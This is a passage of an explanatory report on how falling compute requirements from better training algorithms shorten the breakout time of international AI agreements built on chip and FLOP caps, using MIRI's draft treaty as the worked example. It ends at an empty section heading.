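# How algorithmic efficiency gains shorten the breakout time of an AI agreement

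## Compute limits, breakout time and algorithmic efficiency

Several research groups have proposed international agreements under which states would halt the development of the most dangerous AI systems. Most of these proposals limit computing power, because training an advanced system takes thousands of specialised chips, which other states can look for. The limit works only while training a dangerous system takes more computing power than a state could use undetected. The amount needed keeps falling because researchers keep finding ways to train equally capable systems with less. An agreement with fixed limits therefore gives less protection each year.

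### Counting compute

An AI model consists largely of numbers called parameters, which a computer adjusts during training as it works through examples. This work is measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single arithmetic steps such as a multiplication. A model's training compute is the total FLOP used to train it. People easily confuse this total with a chip's speed, which is measured in FLOP per second. Heim and Koessler (2024) calculate in *Training Compute Thresholds* that one Nvidia A100, a common AI chip, performs about 1.9 × 10^20 FLOP in a week when running at 312 trillion FLOP per second. Ten thousand such chips would perform about 1.9 × 10^24 FLOP in the same time.

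Under an agreement, a chip cap limits the chips that one actor may hold, and so the operations it can perform each second. A training cap limits the total FLOP of one training run. Inspectors can check a chip cap by finding and counting chips, but to check a training cap they have to know what the chips were doing, possibly for months. Under a chip cap alone, a patient actor could eventually complete a training run of any size, even on a small cluster. It makes sense to combine the two, so that the training cap prohibits runs above a set size and the chip cap slows down anyone who attempts one in secret.

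Compute is easier to control than data or algorithms. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) points out that data, algorithms and trained models are easy to share and hard to take back. Chips are physical, so a supplier can withhold them. A large cluster also draws a conspicuous amount of power, and a handful of firms control key steps in making chips. Heim and Koessler add that developers can estimate training compute before training begins, and that outsiders can check the figure without seeing a model's design or data. For an agreement meant to prevent a system from being built, the most important of these advantages is that compute can be estimated in advance.

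Governments have already used training compute as a regulatory threshold. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP. A US executive order required developers to report training above 10^26 FLOP until a later order revoked it in January 2025. Both rules call for disclosure and safety work but allow the training itself. They also rely on developers' own figures. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) found that the EU, the US and the UK all lacked an independent technical means of checking them. Rival states are unlikely to accept an agreement that relies on unverified figures.

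### Breakout time and detection time

Breakout time is how long a party takes to get the prohibited capability after deciding to break the agreement. The term comes from nuclear diplomacy, where the negotiators of the 2015 Iran deal aimed to keep Iran at least a year away from a bomb. Detection time is how long the other parties take to learn of a violation after it starts.

What the other parties can do depends on the gap between breakout time and detection time. Suppose a covert project (AI research or training that a party hides from inspectors) takes twelve months, and foreign intelligence services notice it after four. The other parties then have eight months to protest, impose sanctions, restart their own programmes or disable the data centre. If the project takes only three months, they find out after the capability exists. The agreement can then no longer prevent the breakout, and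 it deters little, because a government considering cheating can expect to finish before anyone objects. If detection comes only shortly before the project finishes, governments may not have enough time to agree on a response.

*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) uses an economic model to study a related problem, in which two rival countries pause development and either may advance in secret. In its illustrative example, the trailing country would need 12 months to catch up with the paused leader at the start of the pause, but only 5.74 months two years later, because its stock of chips keeps growing. Once this window falls below 6.89 months, in month 18.9, the monitoring needed to deter a secret advance costs more than the agreement is worth to one of the parties. The example's inputs are scenario assumptions. Better methods also shorten the window. For a single training run, a project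 that makes its methods three times as efficient gains about as much as one that triples its chips, without having extra chips to hide.

### Efficiency gains and halving times

An efficiency gain lets developers reach the same capability with less training compute, or train a more capable model with the same compute. An essay on AI software progress by the research group Epoch AI illustrates this with a graph of capability against training compute, with compute on a logarithmic scale. Models that share one set of methods lie on a rising line, and better algorithms or data shift that line to the left. For instance, OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b does much better than the older GPT-3 on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, although both took the same amount of training compute.

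Breakout time depends on the horizontal distance between the old and new lines, because the prohibited capability stays fixed while the compute needed to reach it falls. The compute-equivalent gain of a new method is the factor by which it cuts the compute needed to match an older method's result. (Epoch AI calls this "compute efficiency gain".) With a gain of 4, a run of 10^24 FLOP does what used to take 4 × 10^24. The picture assumes that the two lines are parallel. If the new line is steeper, the gain grows with the size of the run.

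Effective compute is training compute multiplied by the compute-equivalent gain since a reference year. A run of 10^24 FLOP with methods ten times as efficient as that year's has an effective compute of 10^25 FLOP. Heim and Koessler note that researchers have not agreed on which measure of performance to use or when in a model's life to apply it, and they advise regulators not to base rules on effective compute for now. Agreements cap raw FLOP, even though the capability that worries the parties depends on effective compute.

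Researchers usually state the pace of efficiency gains as "times per year". At 3× a year, a capability that takes 9 × 10^24 FLOP today takes 3 × 10^24 in a year and 10^24 in two. For work on breakout times the halving time, *h*, is handier: the time in which the compute needed for a given capability falls by half. If the requirement falls by a factor *g* each year, it falls by *g*^(*t*/12) in *t* months. Setting that equal to 2 gives

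*h* = 12 × ln 2 / ln *g* months,

and in the other direction *g* = 2^(12/*h*).

| Efficiency gain per year | Halving time | Time for a requirement to fall from 10^24 to 10^22 FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| 3× | 7.6 months | 50 months |
| 10× | 3.6 months | 24 months |
| 60× | 2.0 months | 13.5 months |

The Epoch AI essay puts the current pace at around 10× a year, with 80% odds that it lies between 2× and 50×. That range corresponds to halving times from a year down to about two months. Some disagreements are smaller when expressed as halving times. For example, estimates of 10× and 60× a year differ by a factor of six, but their halving times differ by a factor of less than two. The formula assumes a steady pace, but the pace of real research varies.

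### The MIRI draft agreement

In November 2025, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies the dangers of superhuman AI, published a full draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025). The treaty would create a coalition led by the United States and China to keep anyone from building artificial superintelligence (ASI), AI much smarter than humans at every cognitive task, until people know how to do so safely. This report uses the treaty as its running example from here on because it is specific enough to calculate with.

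| Activity | Rule in the draft |
|---|---|
| Training run above 10^24 FLOP | Prohibited |
| Training run from 10^22 to 10^24 FLOP | Legal with advance approval, under monitoring, and only with methods on an approved list |
| Training run below 10^22 FLOP | Free |
| Further training of a model that predates the agreement | Prohibited above 10^23 FLOP |
| Holding chips with more computing capacity than 16 H100s | Only in declared facilities open to inspection |
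| Running models that already exist | Legal |
| Research that would advance general AI capabilities or weaken verification | Prohibited or under supervision |

Sixteen H100s, which are Nvidia data-centre chips, cost about $500,000 in 2025. Scher and colleagues chose the 16-chip limit to fit the training caps. With 8-bit arithmetic and the chips busy half the time, an undeclared cluster of that size could pass the monitoring threshold of 10^22 FLOP in 7.3 days, but would need two years to reach the prohibition threshold of 10^24 FLOP.

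When the draft appeared, developers had already trained models with more compute than its cap of 10^24 FLOP. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model close to the state of the art in August 2025, took about 3 × 10^24 FLOP, and between 50 and 100 models had passed 10^24 by the middle of that year. Many of their developers had released the parameters publicly, and no treaty can recall those copies. The draft therefore sets a separate limit of 10^23 FLOP on further training. A covert project could start from one of these released models rather than from scratch.

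The agreement would restrict research on more efficient training methods, ways to spread training over many small sites, and better AI chips. The drafters dislike banning research, but they defend the ban by pointing to efficiency gains. They take a rate of 3× a year from earlier work and argue that the largest cluster that can safely go unmonitored shrinks by the same factor. At that rate, a limit of 16 H100s would fall to fewer than six after one year and less than one after three. Eventually the agreement would have to cover consumer computers. An average can also hide sudden jumps. The transformer, the network design behind today's language models, by itself cut the compute needed for training by an estimated factor of 7.2, equal to around two years of progress at the average rate. Inspectors would find it harder to verify a research ban than to count chips.

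The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) would rather limit capabilities directly, but developers learn what a model can do only after they have trained it, and by then a dangerous model may exist. MIRI's companion essay, *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement*, defends FLOP as a substitute that people can define and enforce ahead of time. FLOP tracks cost, and it tracks capability reasonably well, especially if the research ban holds.

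The essay acknowledges several weaknesses. Good data and algorithms can beat a larger amount of compute. Nobody understands well how compute used after the main training run, or while a model is answering, translates into capability. The rules for counting FLOP are unsettled. Even the limit of 16 H100s "probably isn't reliably monitorable", and a large hidden cluster would defeat the scheme. Scher and colleagues also grant that leaving the world's chips in existence may make breakout time too short. If the parties dismantled the chips and the factories that make them, a violator might need a decade or more to rebuild. The drafters chose to keep the chips so that people could go on using today's AI, and they trust verification and enforcement to compensate for the shorter breakout time.

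### How well compute stands in for capability

Heim and Koessler argue for using training compute as a proxy for a model's risk. Compute correlates with a model's loss, the error that training reduces. Loss correlates with capability, and capability with risk. Each correlation is loose, so they call compute a "very crude proxy" for risk. They still prefer it as a first filter because it is much harder to game than a capability test. A developer who uses less compute with the same methods gets a weaker model. Regulators would use compute to decide which models to examine more closely, then test those models to decide what precautions to require.

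Sara Hooker, a machine-learning researcher, thinks the link between training compute and capability is too unstable to support a fixed compute limit. *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (Hooker, 2024) lists small models that outperform much larger ones, such as Aya 23 8B, which beats BLOOM 176B with 4.5% of the parameters. These comparisons can overstate the compute saved, because a small model can train on far more text. Her stronger evidence is that cleaner data, better tuning after the main training run and extra computation when the model is used have all raised performance without a matching rise in training compute. Forecasters have a poor record of predicting which abilities appear at which scale. Hooker also objects that no government has justified choosing 10^25 or 10^26 operations over some other number.

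*NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy* (2025) describes a clear lack of consensus among researchers on compute thresholds. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) advises against basing thresholds on training compute alone, partly because efficiency gains may force very frequent updates. Both sides of this debate were considering domestic regulation, so their published arguments need some adapting to apply to an international agreement.

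Heim and Koessler's defence of compute thresholds is somewhat weaker when applied to an AI agreement. They treat efficiency gains as natural progress, distinct from deliberate evasion, and expect them to weaken a threshold gradually. A treaty partner has no reason to care about this distinction, because a covert project with better methods needs less compute whatever the motive for developing them. They also treat compute as a first filter to be followed by tests of the model, but nobody can test a model that its owner is hiding. Hooker proposes a threshold that adjusts each year to the models released that year, combined with an index of several performance measures. A halt would stop the releases needed to adjust the threshold, and the index requires a trained model to measure. Compute remains the quantity that other states have some chance of checking from outside, so an estimate of breakout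 time has to rely on it and will share its faults.

The largest of those faults is that nobody knows how much compute a dangerous capability needs. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) says this is true of both superintelligence and an automated AI researcher. The scaling laws that companies use for planning predict a model's loss, which must then be translated into real abilities, and they hold only for fixed algorithms and data quality. MIRI calls its own caps a gamble. It is betting that 10^24 FLOP will not produce superintelligence with the methods known when the agreement is signed, and that 10^22 FLOP will not do so even with any methods developed illegally afterwards.

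Every target figure in a breakout calculation, whether 10^25 or 10^27 FLOP, is an assumption, and an analyst should label it as one. The analyst can use the halving time to calculate how far a wrong assumption shifts the breakout date. If the true requirement is a tenth of the assumed one, a given hidden cluster could meet it 3.3 halving times earlier than expected. That is about 25 months earlier if algorithmic efficiency improves 3× a year, 12 months at 10× and a little under 7 at 60×.

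## Calculating breakout time when efficiency keeps improving

### A run with frozen algorithms

Suppose that nobody improves training methods after an agreement takes effect. A covert project then needs a fixed amount of training compute, *C*, to reach the prohibited capability. Its cluster supplies operations at a fixed rate, *R*, which is the number of chips, times the peak speed of each chip, times utilisation (the share of the peak that real training achieves). The run lasts

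*T*₀ = *C* / *R*.

An H100 performs about 10^15 operations per second in 16-bit arithmetic, and about twice as many in the less precise 8-bit arithmetic. Scher and colleagues call 8-bit training at 50% utilisation realistic but optimistic. With those settings, a run of 10^24 FLOP takes two years on 16 H100s, 117 days on 100, and 11.7 days on 1,000. Smaller clusters take longer but are harder to find. Scher and colleagues expect that intelligence services could locate a site with 10,000 chips fairly easily. They are unsure about 1,000, and think the search may become quite difficult below 100.

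Besides training the model, a breakout project has to assemble its chips, prepare data, and tune and test the trained model. These other steps take time *P*, which we assume better algorithms do not shorten. If algorithms do not improve, breakout time is *T*₀ + *P*, no matter how old the agreement is.

### Why a violator may gain by waiting

Now let the compute requirement fall with a halving time *h*. The algebra is tidier with a slightly longer period, τ = *h* / ln 2, in which the requirement falls to about 37% of its starting value (a factor of *e*). At 3× a year, the older published average that MIRI uses, τ is 10.9 months. At 10×, Epoch AI's more recent central estimate, it is 5.2 months. A project that starts its run *t* months after signing, with the best methods of that date, needs only

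*T*₀ e^(−*t*/τ)

months to complete it. The run ends at

*F*(*t*) = *t* + *T*₀ e^(−*t*/τ).

Each day of delay shortens the run by its current length divided by τ, in days. While the run would last longer than τ, this saves more than the day spent waiting. Further delay loses time once the run would last less than τ, so the earliest finish comes from waiting until it would last exactly τ.

Take a hidden cluster of 1,000 H100s, with 16-bit arithmetic and 50% utilisation, and a target of 5 × 10^26 FLOP. That was roughly the size of the largest training runs when the MIRI draft appeared. With efficiency improving 3× a year, the choice looks like this:

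| Start of the run, years after signing | Length of the run, years | Finish, years after signing |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 31.7 | 31.7 |
| 1 | 10.6 | 11.6 |
| 2 | 3.5 | 5.5 |
| 3 | 1.2 | 4.2 |
| 4 | 0.4 | 4.4 |

The best start is 3.2 years after signing, when the run would take 10.9 months. To get the general formula, set *T*₀ e^(−*t*/τ) equal to τ and solve for *t*. The wait is τ ln(*T*₀/τ), and adding the run itself gives the earliest finish after signing:

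τ (1 + ln(*T*₀/τ)), plus *P*.

This holds only if *T*₀ is longer than τ. Otherwise the project should start at once, and the breakout time is *T*₀ + *P* as before. For example, the same 1,000 chips could complete a run of 10^24 FLOP in under two weeks, so a party that needed no more than that would gain nothing by waiting. Adding all of *P* also slightly overstates the breakout time, because a project can buy chips and collect data while it waits, so only the work that must follow the run delays the finish.

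### Earlier versions of the argument

Astronomers worked out the waiting rule for buying computers in the 1990s. *The Effects of Moore's Law and Slacking on Large Computations* (Gottbrath et al., 1999) assumes that the computing power available at a given price doubles every 18 months, following Moore's law. It shows that a large enough calculation finishes sooner if you wait and then buy a faster machine. The critical timescale, equivalent to τ, is 18 months divided by ln 2, or 26 months. *Computational Asteroseismology* therefore advises against starting any computation that would take longer than 26 months on today's technology.

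Sevilla, Besiroglu and colleagues (2022), in *The longest training run*, applied the idea to an AI developer with a fixed budget and deadline who has to decide when to buy chips and start training. Starting later means better chips but less time to use them. If the compute that a dollar buys grows at a continuous rate *g* per year, the developer gets the most compute from a run of length 1/*g*. This is the same as τ, although their developer fixes the deadline and maximises compute, whereas a violator fixes the capability and minimises the finishing time.

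Sevilla and colleagues estimated that the longest sensible training run would be 3.6 years if hardware alone improved, and 1.2 years if algorithms improved too. They took their rate of algorithmic progress from work on image recognition, where efficiency had improved 44-fold in seven years, and suspected that it was too slow for language models. A later update by Epoch AI uses 3× a year for algorithms and 1.35× for hardware, which lowers the limit to 8.6 months, with a range from 6.1 to 14.2. A covert project under a chip cap cannot count on better hardware, and algorithmic progress of 3× a year alone gives the 10.9-month limit used above.

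*Empirical Evidence Against "The Longest Training Run"*, a 2023 test of the model, compared it with 95 past training runs and found little sign that developers behave as it predicts. The runs used chips that were on average 2.5 years out of date. Researchers in the EleutherAI community, who train open models, said that progress is too hard to predict for them to plan around it. Still, the longest run lasted six months, which exceeded only the tightest of the model's limits (5.4 months). A reply to the paper defends the limit of about a year, arguing that it caps run lengths even if developers choose them for other reasons, such as avoiding a late release.

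A violator might plan no better than these developers did, but an agreement has to hold against one that plans well. The waiting formula gives the earliest date such a violator could finish under the stated assumptions. It does not predict what a government would do.

### A dispute about 16 chips

When MIRI published its proposal online, a commenter objected that the limit of 16 H100s was too strict. The largest training runs of the time took about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, and no catastrophe had followed. Sixteen H100s at 50% utilisation supply 8 × 10^15 operations per second, so they would need 6.25 × 10^10 seconds, or 1,981 years, for such a run. That is far longer than anyone expects the ban to last. The commenter thought 50 years would be enough protection, which gives a limit of about 64 chips if algorithms improve tenfold over that period.

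The tenfold allowance is much too small, though the arithmetic is right. At 3× a year, algorithms improve tenfold in 25 months. Another participant pointed out that the past 50 years had brought more than a tenfold gain. With the waiting formula, the 1,981 years shrink to 7.9, because the party would wait seven years and then train for 10.9 months. At 10× a year, it would finish 4.1 years after signing.

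| Cluster | Frozen algorithms | 3× a year | 10× a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 H100s | 1,981 years | 7.9 years | 4.1 years |
| 64 H100s | 495 years | 6.6 years | 3.5 years |
| 1,000 H100s | 31.7 years | 4.1 years | 2.3 years |
| 10,000 H100s | 3.2 years | 2.0 years | 1.3 years |

All the figures are for 5 × 10^26 FLOP in 16-bit arithmetic and leave out *P*.

The times in the frozen column fall in proportion to the number of chips. Those in the other two columns fall much less, because *R* now appears only inside the logarithm. Going from 16 chips to 1,000 multiplies computing power by more than 60 but saves less than four years at 3× and less than two at 10×. A party with half as many chips can compensate by waiting until the requirement has halved, so **doubling the cluster brings the earliest finish forward by exactly one halving time**, which is 7.6 months at 3× a year and 3.6 at 10×.

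Under the commenter's proposal, raising the limit from 16 chips to 64 would therefore shorten breakout time by only two halving times, or about 15 months at 3× a year. Scher and colleagues mention that the limit might have to come down to 8 chips, which would add only 7.6 months. Slowing research would lengthen breakout time far more, because τ multiplies the whole expression. If τ doubled, the 4.1 years for 16 chips at 10× would become 7.6. However, *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025) concludes that compute caps alone are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically.

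MIRI's staff replied that most of the disagreement came from the target, since the commenter had used 5 × 10^26 FLOP and their training cap is 10^24. They also recommended counting in 8-bit arithmetic, which doubles the speed of each chip. Together these changes divide the 1,981 years by 1,000 and give MIRI's figure of two years.

When developers can wait for better algorithms, the capability they are aiming for affects breakout time more than the choice of arithmetic does. Switching to 8-bit takes one halving time off the earliest finish, leaving 7.3 years if efficiency improves 3× a year and 3.8 years at 10×. If the dangerous capability lies just above the cap, at 10^24 FLOP with the methods known at signing, sixteen chips could reach it in about 20 months at 3× a year, or 13 months at 10×. The commenter assumed that danger begins somewhere beyond the largest existing models. MIRI would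 rather not rely on that assumption, and the formulas cannot be used to test it.

Breakout time also depends on when the agreement starts, so *C* has to be the requirement on that day. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute expected its agreement to take effect one to two years after publication, and efficiency would keep improving in the meantime. For a cluster small enough that it would finish sooner by waiting for better algorithms before training, each year of negotiation cuts a year from the time between signing and the earliest possible finish. The 7.9 years for 16 chips would therefore become about 6 after a two-year delay.

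### Breakout time as the agreement ages

The earliest finish is a calendar date, but breakout time is measured from the decision to cheat, which a party can make at any point during the agreement. Let *a* be the agreement's age when the party makes that decision.

If the best starting date still lies ahead, the party waits for it. It finishes on the same day whether it made up its mind last year or this morning, so breakout time falls by one day with each day that passes:

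τ (1 + ln(*T*₀/τ)) − *a*, plus *P*.

Once the best starting date has passed, the party starts immediately. Breakout time is then

*T*₀ e^(−*a*/τ), plus *P*,

which falls exponentially towards *P*. The two expressions agree at the changeover, where both equal τ + *P*. For the hidden cluster of 1,000 H100s and the target of 5 × 10^26 FLOP, the figures without *P* are:

| Age of the agreement at the decision | 3× a year | 10× a year |
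|---|---|---|
| 0 years | 50 months | 28 months |
| 1 year | 38 months | 16 months |
| 2 years | 26 months | 3.8 months |
| 3 years | 14 months | 12 days |
| 4 years | 4.7 months | 1 day |
| 5 years | 1.6 months | a few hours |

In the last rows, *P* makes up nearly all of the breakout time. For an old agreement, estimating *P* well therefore matters more than refining the estimate of *h*.

After the changeover, doubling the chips also halves the time again, because the project no longer waits. This is true of an open breakout from the start. If a government seized a declared facility with 100,000 H100s, it could complete the 5 × 10^26 FLOP in 116 days, or in 39 days if it started a year later with algorithms three times as efficient. It would have no reason to wait. The logarithmic relationship between chips and breakout time protects an agreement only against clusters so small that their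 owners would need years to finish.

For those small clusters, the other parties' position is worse than the table suggests. A party that waits may be breaking no rule, because the MIRI draft lets it keep 16 H100s undeclared. If illegal methods research is going on elsewhere, the party's own violation begins only with the run. The other parties therefore cannot use the years of waiting to respond to that violation. They have only the run itself, of length τ, and whatever part of *P* comes after it. If they need four months to notice the run, they have about seven months left when efficiency improves 3× a year and five weeks at 10×.

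Holding a hidden cluster of 1,000 chips is itself a violation, and inspectors could find it at any time while the party waits for efficiency to improve. The party could shorten this period of risk by acquiring the chips later, or by hiding more chips for less time, though a larger cluster is easier to find.

All of this supposes that a project fixes its methods when the run begins. Suppose instead that it could adopt each improvement during the run and keep all its earlier progress. It would then do best to start on the first day, and would finish after

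τ ln(1 + *T*₀/τ).

For 16 chips at 3× a year, this gives 7.0 years instead of 7.9. The time saved is never more than one τ, and here it requires the project to train illegally for seven years instead of eleven months. Real runs fall between the two cases, because developers sometimes change methods midway.

Gan's model of a pause resembles this second case. Growing compute feeds into research already under way, so a country gains nothing by starting late. Over the first two years, the trailing country's catch-up time shrinks by only about a quarter of a day per day. This is partly because the country initially gets 81% of its progress by absorbing what the leader already knows, and extra compute does not speed that up.

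### When the capability fits under the training cap

Efficiency gains also weaken an agreement without any hidden chips. *The Closing Window* (2026) distinguishes this problem, in which dangerous training may come to need less compute than the legal threshold on clusters that inspectors visit regularly, from the problem that such training may come to fit on clusters too small for anyone to monitor. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) calculates that if efficiency improves 3× a year, a job that needs 10,000 H100s would need only about 1,000 two years later, few enough that intelligence services might miss them.

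The date at which the capability fits under the cap is simple to calculate. The requirement after *t* months is *C* e^(−*t*/τ). Setting this equal to the cap gives

*t* = *h* × log₂(*C* / cap).

The logarithm is the number of times the compute requirement has to halve. If the capability takes 100 times the permitted compute at signing, the requirement has to halve 6.6 times, which takes 4.2 years if efficiency improves 3× a year and two years if it improves 10× a year. This time does not depend on the number of chips or the length of the run. After that date, a party can train the prohibited capability without exceeding the training cap.

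The MIRI draft has two thresholds, and the compute needed for a given capability would fall below them on different dates. A capability that takes 5 × 10^26 FLOP at signing needs a 500-fold reduction to reach the prohibition threshold of 10^24 FLOP. That takes 5.7 years if efficiency improves 3× a year, or 2.7 years at 10×. A party would still have to hide the new methods from inspectors who read its training code. Inspectors don't read the code for training runs below 10^22 FLOP, but reaching that threshold requires a 50,000-fold reduction, which takes 9.8 years at 3× or 4.7 years at 10×.

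These dates should be compared with those for covert clusters, because the agreement fails at whichever comes first. At 3× a year, a hidden cluster of 1,000 H100s reaches the capability after 4.1 years, before the capability fits under the prohibition threshold at 5.7 years. A legal cluster of 16 chips reaches it at 7.9 years, and the capability drops into the unmonitored range at 9.8. The order is the same at 10×, but the four dates fall within a span of less than two and a half years. Tightening only the 16-chip limit would not delay the earliest date.

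### Assumptions behind the formulas

The formulas assume that efficiency improves at a steady exponential rate. If efficiency normally triples each year, an additional jump during the wait as large as the transformer's would bring the finish forward by nearly two years. Progress can also stall. *Simulations* (2012), a guide to scientific computing that uses the same waiting formula for Moore's law, warns that the law is only an extrapolation and will eventually fail. An eight-year estimate depends far more on the efficiency trend continuing than a two-year estimate does.

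A violator cannot know the future rate of efficiency gains either, so it may start at the wrong time. The resulting delays are fairly small. Starting one τ too early delays the finish by 0.72 τ, and starting one τ too late delays it by 0.37 τ. If efficiency improves 3× a year, these delays are about eight months and four months. A violator unsure of the rate therefore loses less time by starting too late than too early, and a later start also keeps its illegal run shorter.

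Under the formulas, the violator also has the best existing methods on the day it starts. A party that learns of each advance a year late will finish a year later, as long as it is small enough that it would be waiting for better methods anyway. This correction could be large under an agreement that keeps new methods secret, or zero if the violator's own laboratory discovers them.

*R* does not include memory, although a training run needs enough to hold the model and the working values stored alongside it. Sixteen H100s have 1,280 GB in total, and the discussion of the 16-chip limit included the objection that no frontier training run of the day would fit. The MIRI draft limits the memory of an undeclared cluster as well as its speed, partly to prevent parties from splitting a run among many small sites. Memory may be a stronger barrier than arithmetic speed to a breakout in the first year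 or two. Relying on it for longer is risky, because later methods may reach the same capability with smaller models.

Chips also wear out. Scher and colleagues put their typical life cycle at only a few years, so a party that waits seven years will probably need new ones. Breakdowns also interrupt training. Sevilla and colleagues cite the logbook of Meta's OPT model, whose engineers could not keep a cluster of 128 machines training for more than a day or two. The simplest way to account for failures is to lower the utilisation figure. If failures cut utilisation from 50% to 25%, a project that is still waiting finishes one halving time later, while one that has passed its best starting date needs twice as long for the run.

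## Reading the measured rates of efficiency gain

For 1,000 hidden H100s, the earliest finish moves by almost two years depending on whether algorithmic efficiency grows 3× or 10× a year. Nobody can observe this rate directly. Researchers record how capable models have become and how much compute went into them, subtract the improvement they would expect from the extra compute, and attribute the rest to better methods. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) compares this with how economists estimate productivity growth, as the growth in output that labour and capital do not explain. Any error in the compute figures, the capability scores or the assumed effect of compute therefore affects the estimated rate.

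### Early measurements

Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown of OpenAI published the first widely used figure in 2020. They took the accuracy of AlexNet, an image-recognition network from 2012, as a fixed target and counted the operations that later networks needed to match it. By 2019 the best of them needed 44 times less compute. That is an efficiency gain of 1.7× a year over seven years, or a halving of the compute needed about every 15 months. Because the target was fixed and the compute figures were not guesses, this result is about as solid as any in the field. However, it covers only one task, at a level of accuracy reached in 2012.

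Language models called for another approach, because they differ in size, training text and date all at once. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, gathered 231 of them from 2012 to 2023. They began with a scaling law that predicts a model's loss, *L*, from its number of parameters, *N*, and the amount of text it trained on, *D*. They then let both quantities count for more each year:

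*L* = *E* + *A* / (*N* e^(*nt*))^α + *B* / (*D* e^(*dt*))^β.

Here *t* is the release date in years, and *n* and *d* are the rates at which better methods increase the effective number of parameters and the effective amount of training text. The other letters are constants. Training compute is roughly proportional to *N* × *D*, so the compute needed for a given loss falls by a factor of e^(*n* + *d*) each year. In the best fit, the compute needed halves every 8.4 months, which is a 2.7× reduction per year. Later writers usually round this to 3×.

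The sum of *n* and *d* was fairly stable, but the split between them was not. In the fit, most of the gain came from better use of text, though small changes to the procedure could shift it to better use of parameters. This instability doesn't affect a breakout estimate, which needs only the sum.

A larger limitation is that the study covers only pre-training, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text. It leaves out post-training, the later tuning that teaches a model to follow instructions or reason step by step. Its data also end in 2023, before the first reasoning models appeared. For both reasons, total gains since then may well be faster than 3×.

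### Why one study has several intervals

The intervals quoted for the 2024 result are more consistent than they seem. The original 95% interval was about 5 to 14 months. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, gives it more precisely as 4.5 to 14.3 months, or 1.8× to 6.3× a year. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites a 2024 study for a rate of 2× to 6×, which looks like the same interval after rounding.

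Anson Ho later recalculated the interval with updated data and got 1.5× to 64× a year, while the central estimate stayed at 3×. The new figures appeared in February 2026 in the Epoch AI essay that also contains the 10× estimate. Some accounts give the study's interval as 2 to 22 months. These are almost certainly the recalculated figures expressed as halving times, since a halving time of 2 months means 64× a year and one of 22 months means 1.46×. Parker Whitfill of MIT found a bug in the study's code, but fixing it changed little.

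Analysts should use the study's wider interval. The slow end hardly changed between the two versions, but the fast end rose tenfold. Breakout time is shortest at the fast end, so the original interval leaves out the cases that most threaten an agreement.

### Estimates from benchmark scores

Loss measures how well a model predicts text, but treaty partners care about what it can do. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) uses test scores instead. A single benchmark is useful for only a year or two, because models score close to zero at first and close to full marks soon afterwards. To get a longer record, the paper places 179 models and 38 benchmarks on one scale, assuming that a score depends on the gap between a model's capability and a benchmark's difficulty. The first GPT-4 scores 1.60 on this scale and GPT-5 scores 2.65. The best models have gained about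 0.55 units a year.

They then assumed that

capability = *k* log(compute) + *b*,

where *k* is the capability that extra compute buys and *b* is the quality of a model's methods. If *b* rises by Δ*b* in a year, the compute needed for a fixed capability falls by a factor of e^(Δ*b*/*k*).

To find *k*, they needed groups of models that differ in compute but share the same methods. Three families from Meta qualified, with four models in each. Across these 12 models *k* averaged 0.168, while *b* rose by 0.297 a year among leading models. The efficiency gain is then e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6× a year. The result depends heavily on which family supplies *k*:

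| Family | *k* | Efficiency gain per year | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA | 0.18 | 5× | 2× to 10× |
| LLaMA 2 | 0.20 | 4× | 1× to 10× |
| LLaMA 3.1 | 0.12 | 20× | 7× to 50× |

Since *k* divides the exponent, a small change in *k* changes the result a lot. Ho and colleagues were suspicious of the LLaMA 3.1 figure but had no strong reason to drop it. Without that model family, the central estimate would be 4× or 5×. The paper gives an overall range of 1× to 50×, and Ho's later essay gives 2× to 50×.

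The same paper also estimates the gain in several other ways. Estimating *k* from every model with a known training compute raises *k* to 0.22 and lowers the gain to about 3× a year. This is probably too low, because newer models tend to have both more compute and better methods, so the fitted line attributes some of the methods' effect to compute. A regression on both compute and release date gives 20× (7× to 40×), but it also has difficulty separating their effects because compute rose over time.

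Ho and colleagues also used a more direct method that does not require *k*. They sorted models into narrow bands of capability and looked for later models that reached the same band with less compute. The ten bands gave rates from 2× to 400× a year, with a median of 10×. The two fastest bands, at 300× and 400×, overlap, so they partly count the same evidence twice. Ho and colleagues trust this method less than their main one. The same set of scores thus supports rates from about 3× to 20× a year, depending on how the analyst separates the effect of compute from the effect of methods.

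*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) uses a different measure of capability, the time horizon. An AI model's time horizon is the length of task it can complete with a 50% success rate, where length is the time a skilled human would need. In the paper's equation, the growth rate of the horizon equals a constant slope times the sum of the growth rates of compute and efficiency. An analyst who knows the slope and the growth rates of the horizon and compute can therefore solve for the growth rate of efficiency.

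They tested the idea on the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 families, where a single slope explained 91% of the variation in horizons within each set of results. They estimated a rate of about 3.5× a year. Ho's essay rounds it to 3× and gives an interval of 2× to 40×.

This looks like independent confirmation of the 2024 study, but it is fairly weak. The interval leaves room for rates ten times higher. One of its two families is also the one that gave Ho and colleagues their 20×, so the measure of capability clearly matters as much as the choice of models. Whitfill and colleagues inferred the Qwen horizons from other benchmarks, and they advise giving their direct measurements of Llama less weight than METR's usual ones. (METR is the nonprofit that devised the measure.)

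### Lines through the cheapest models

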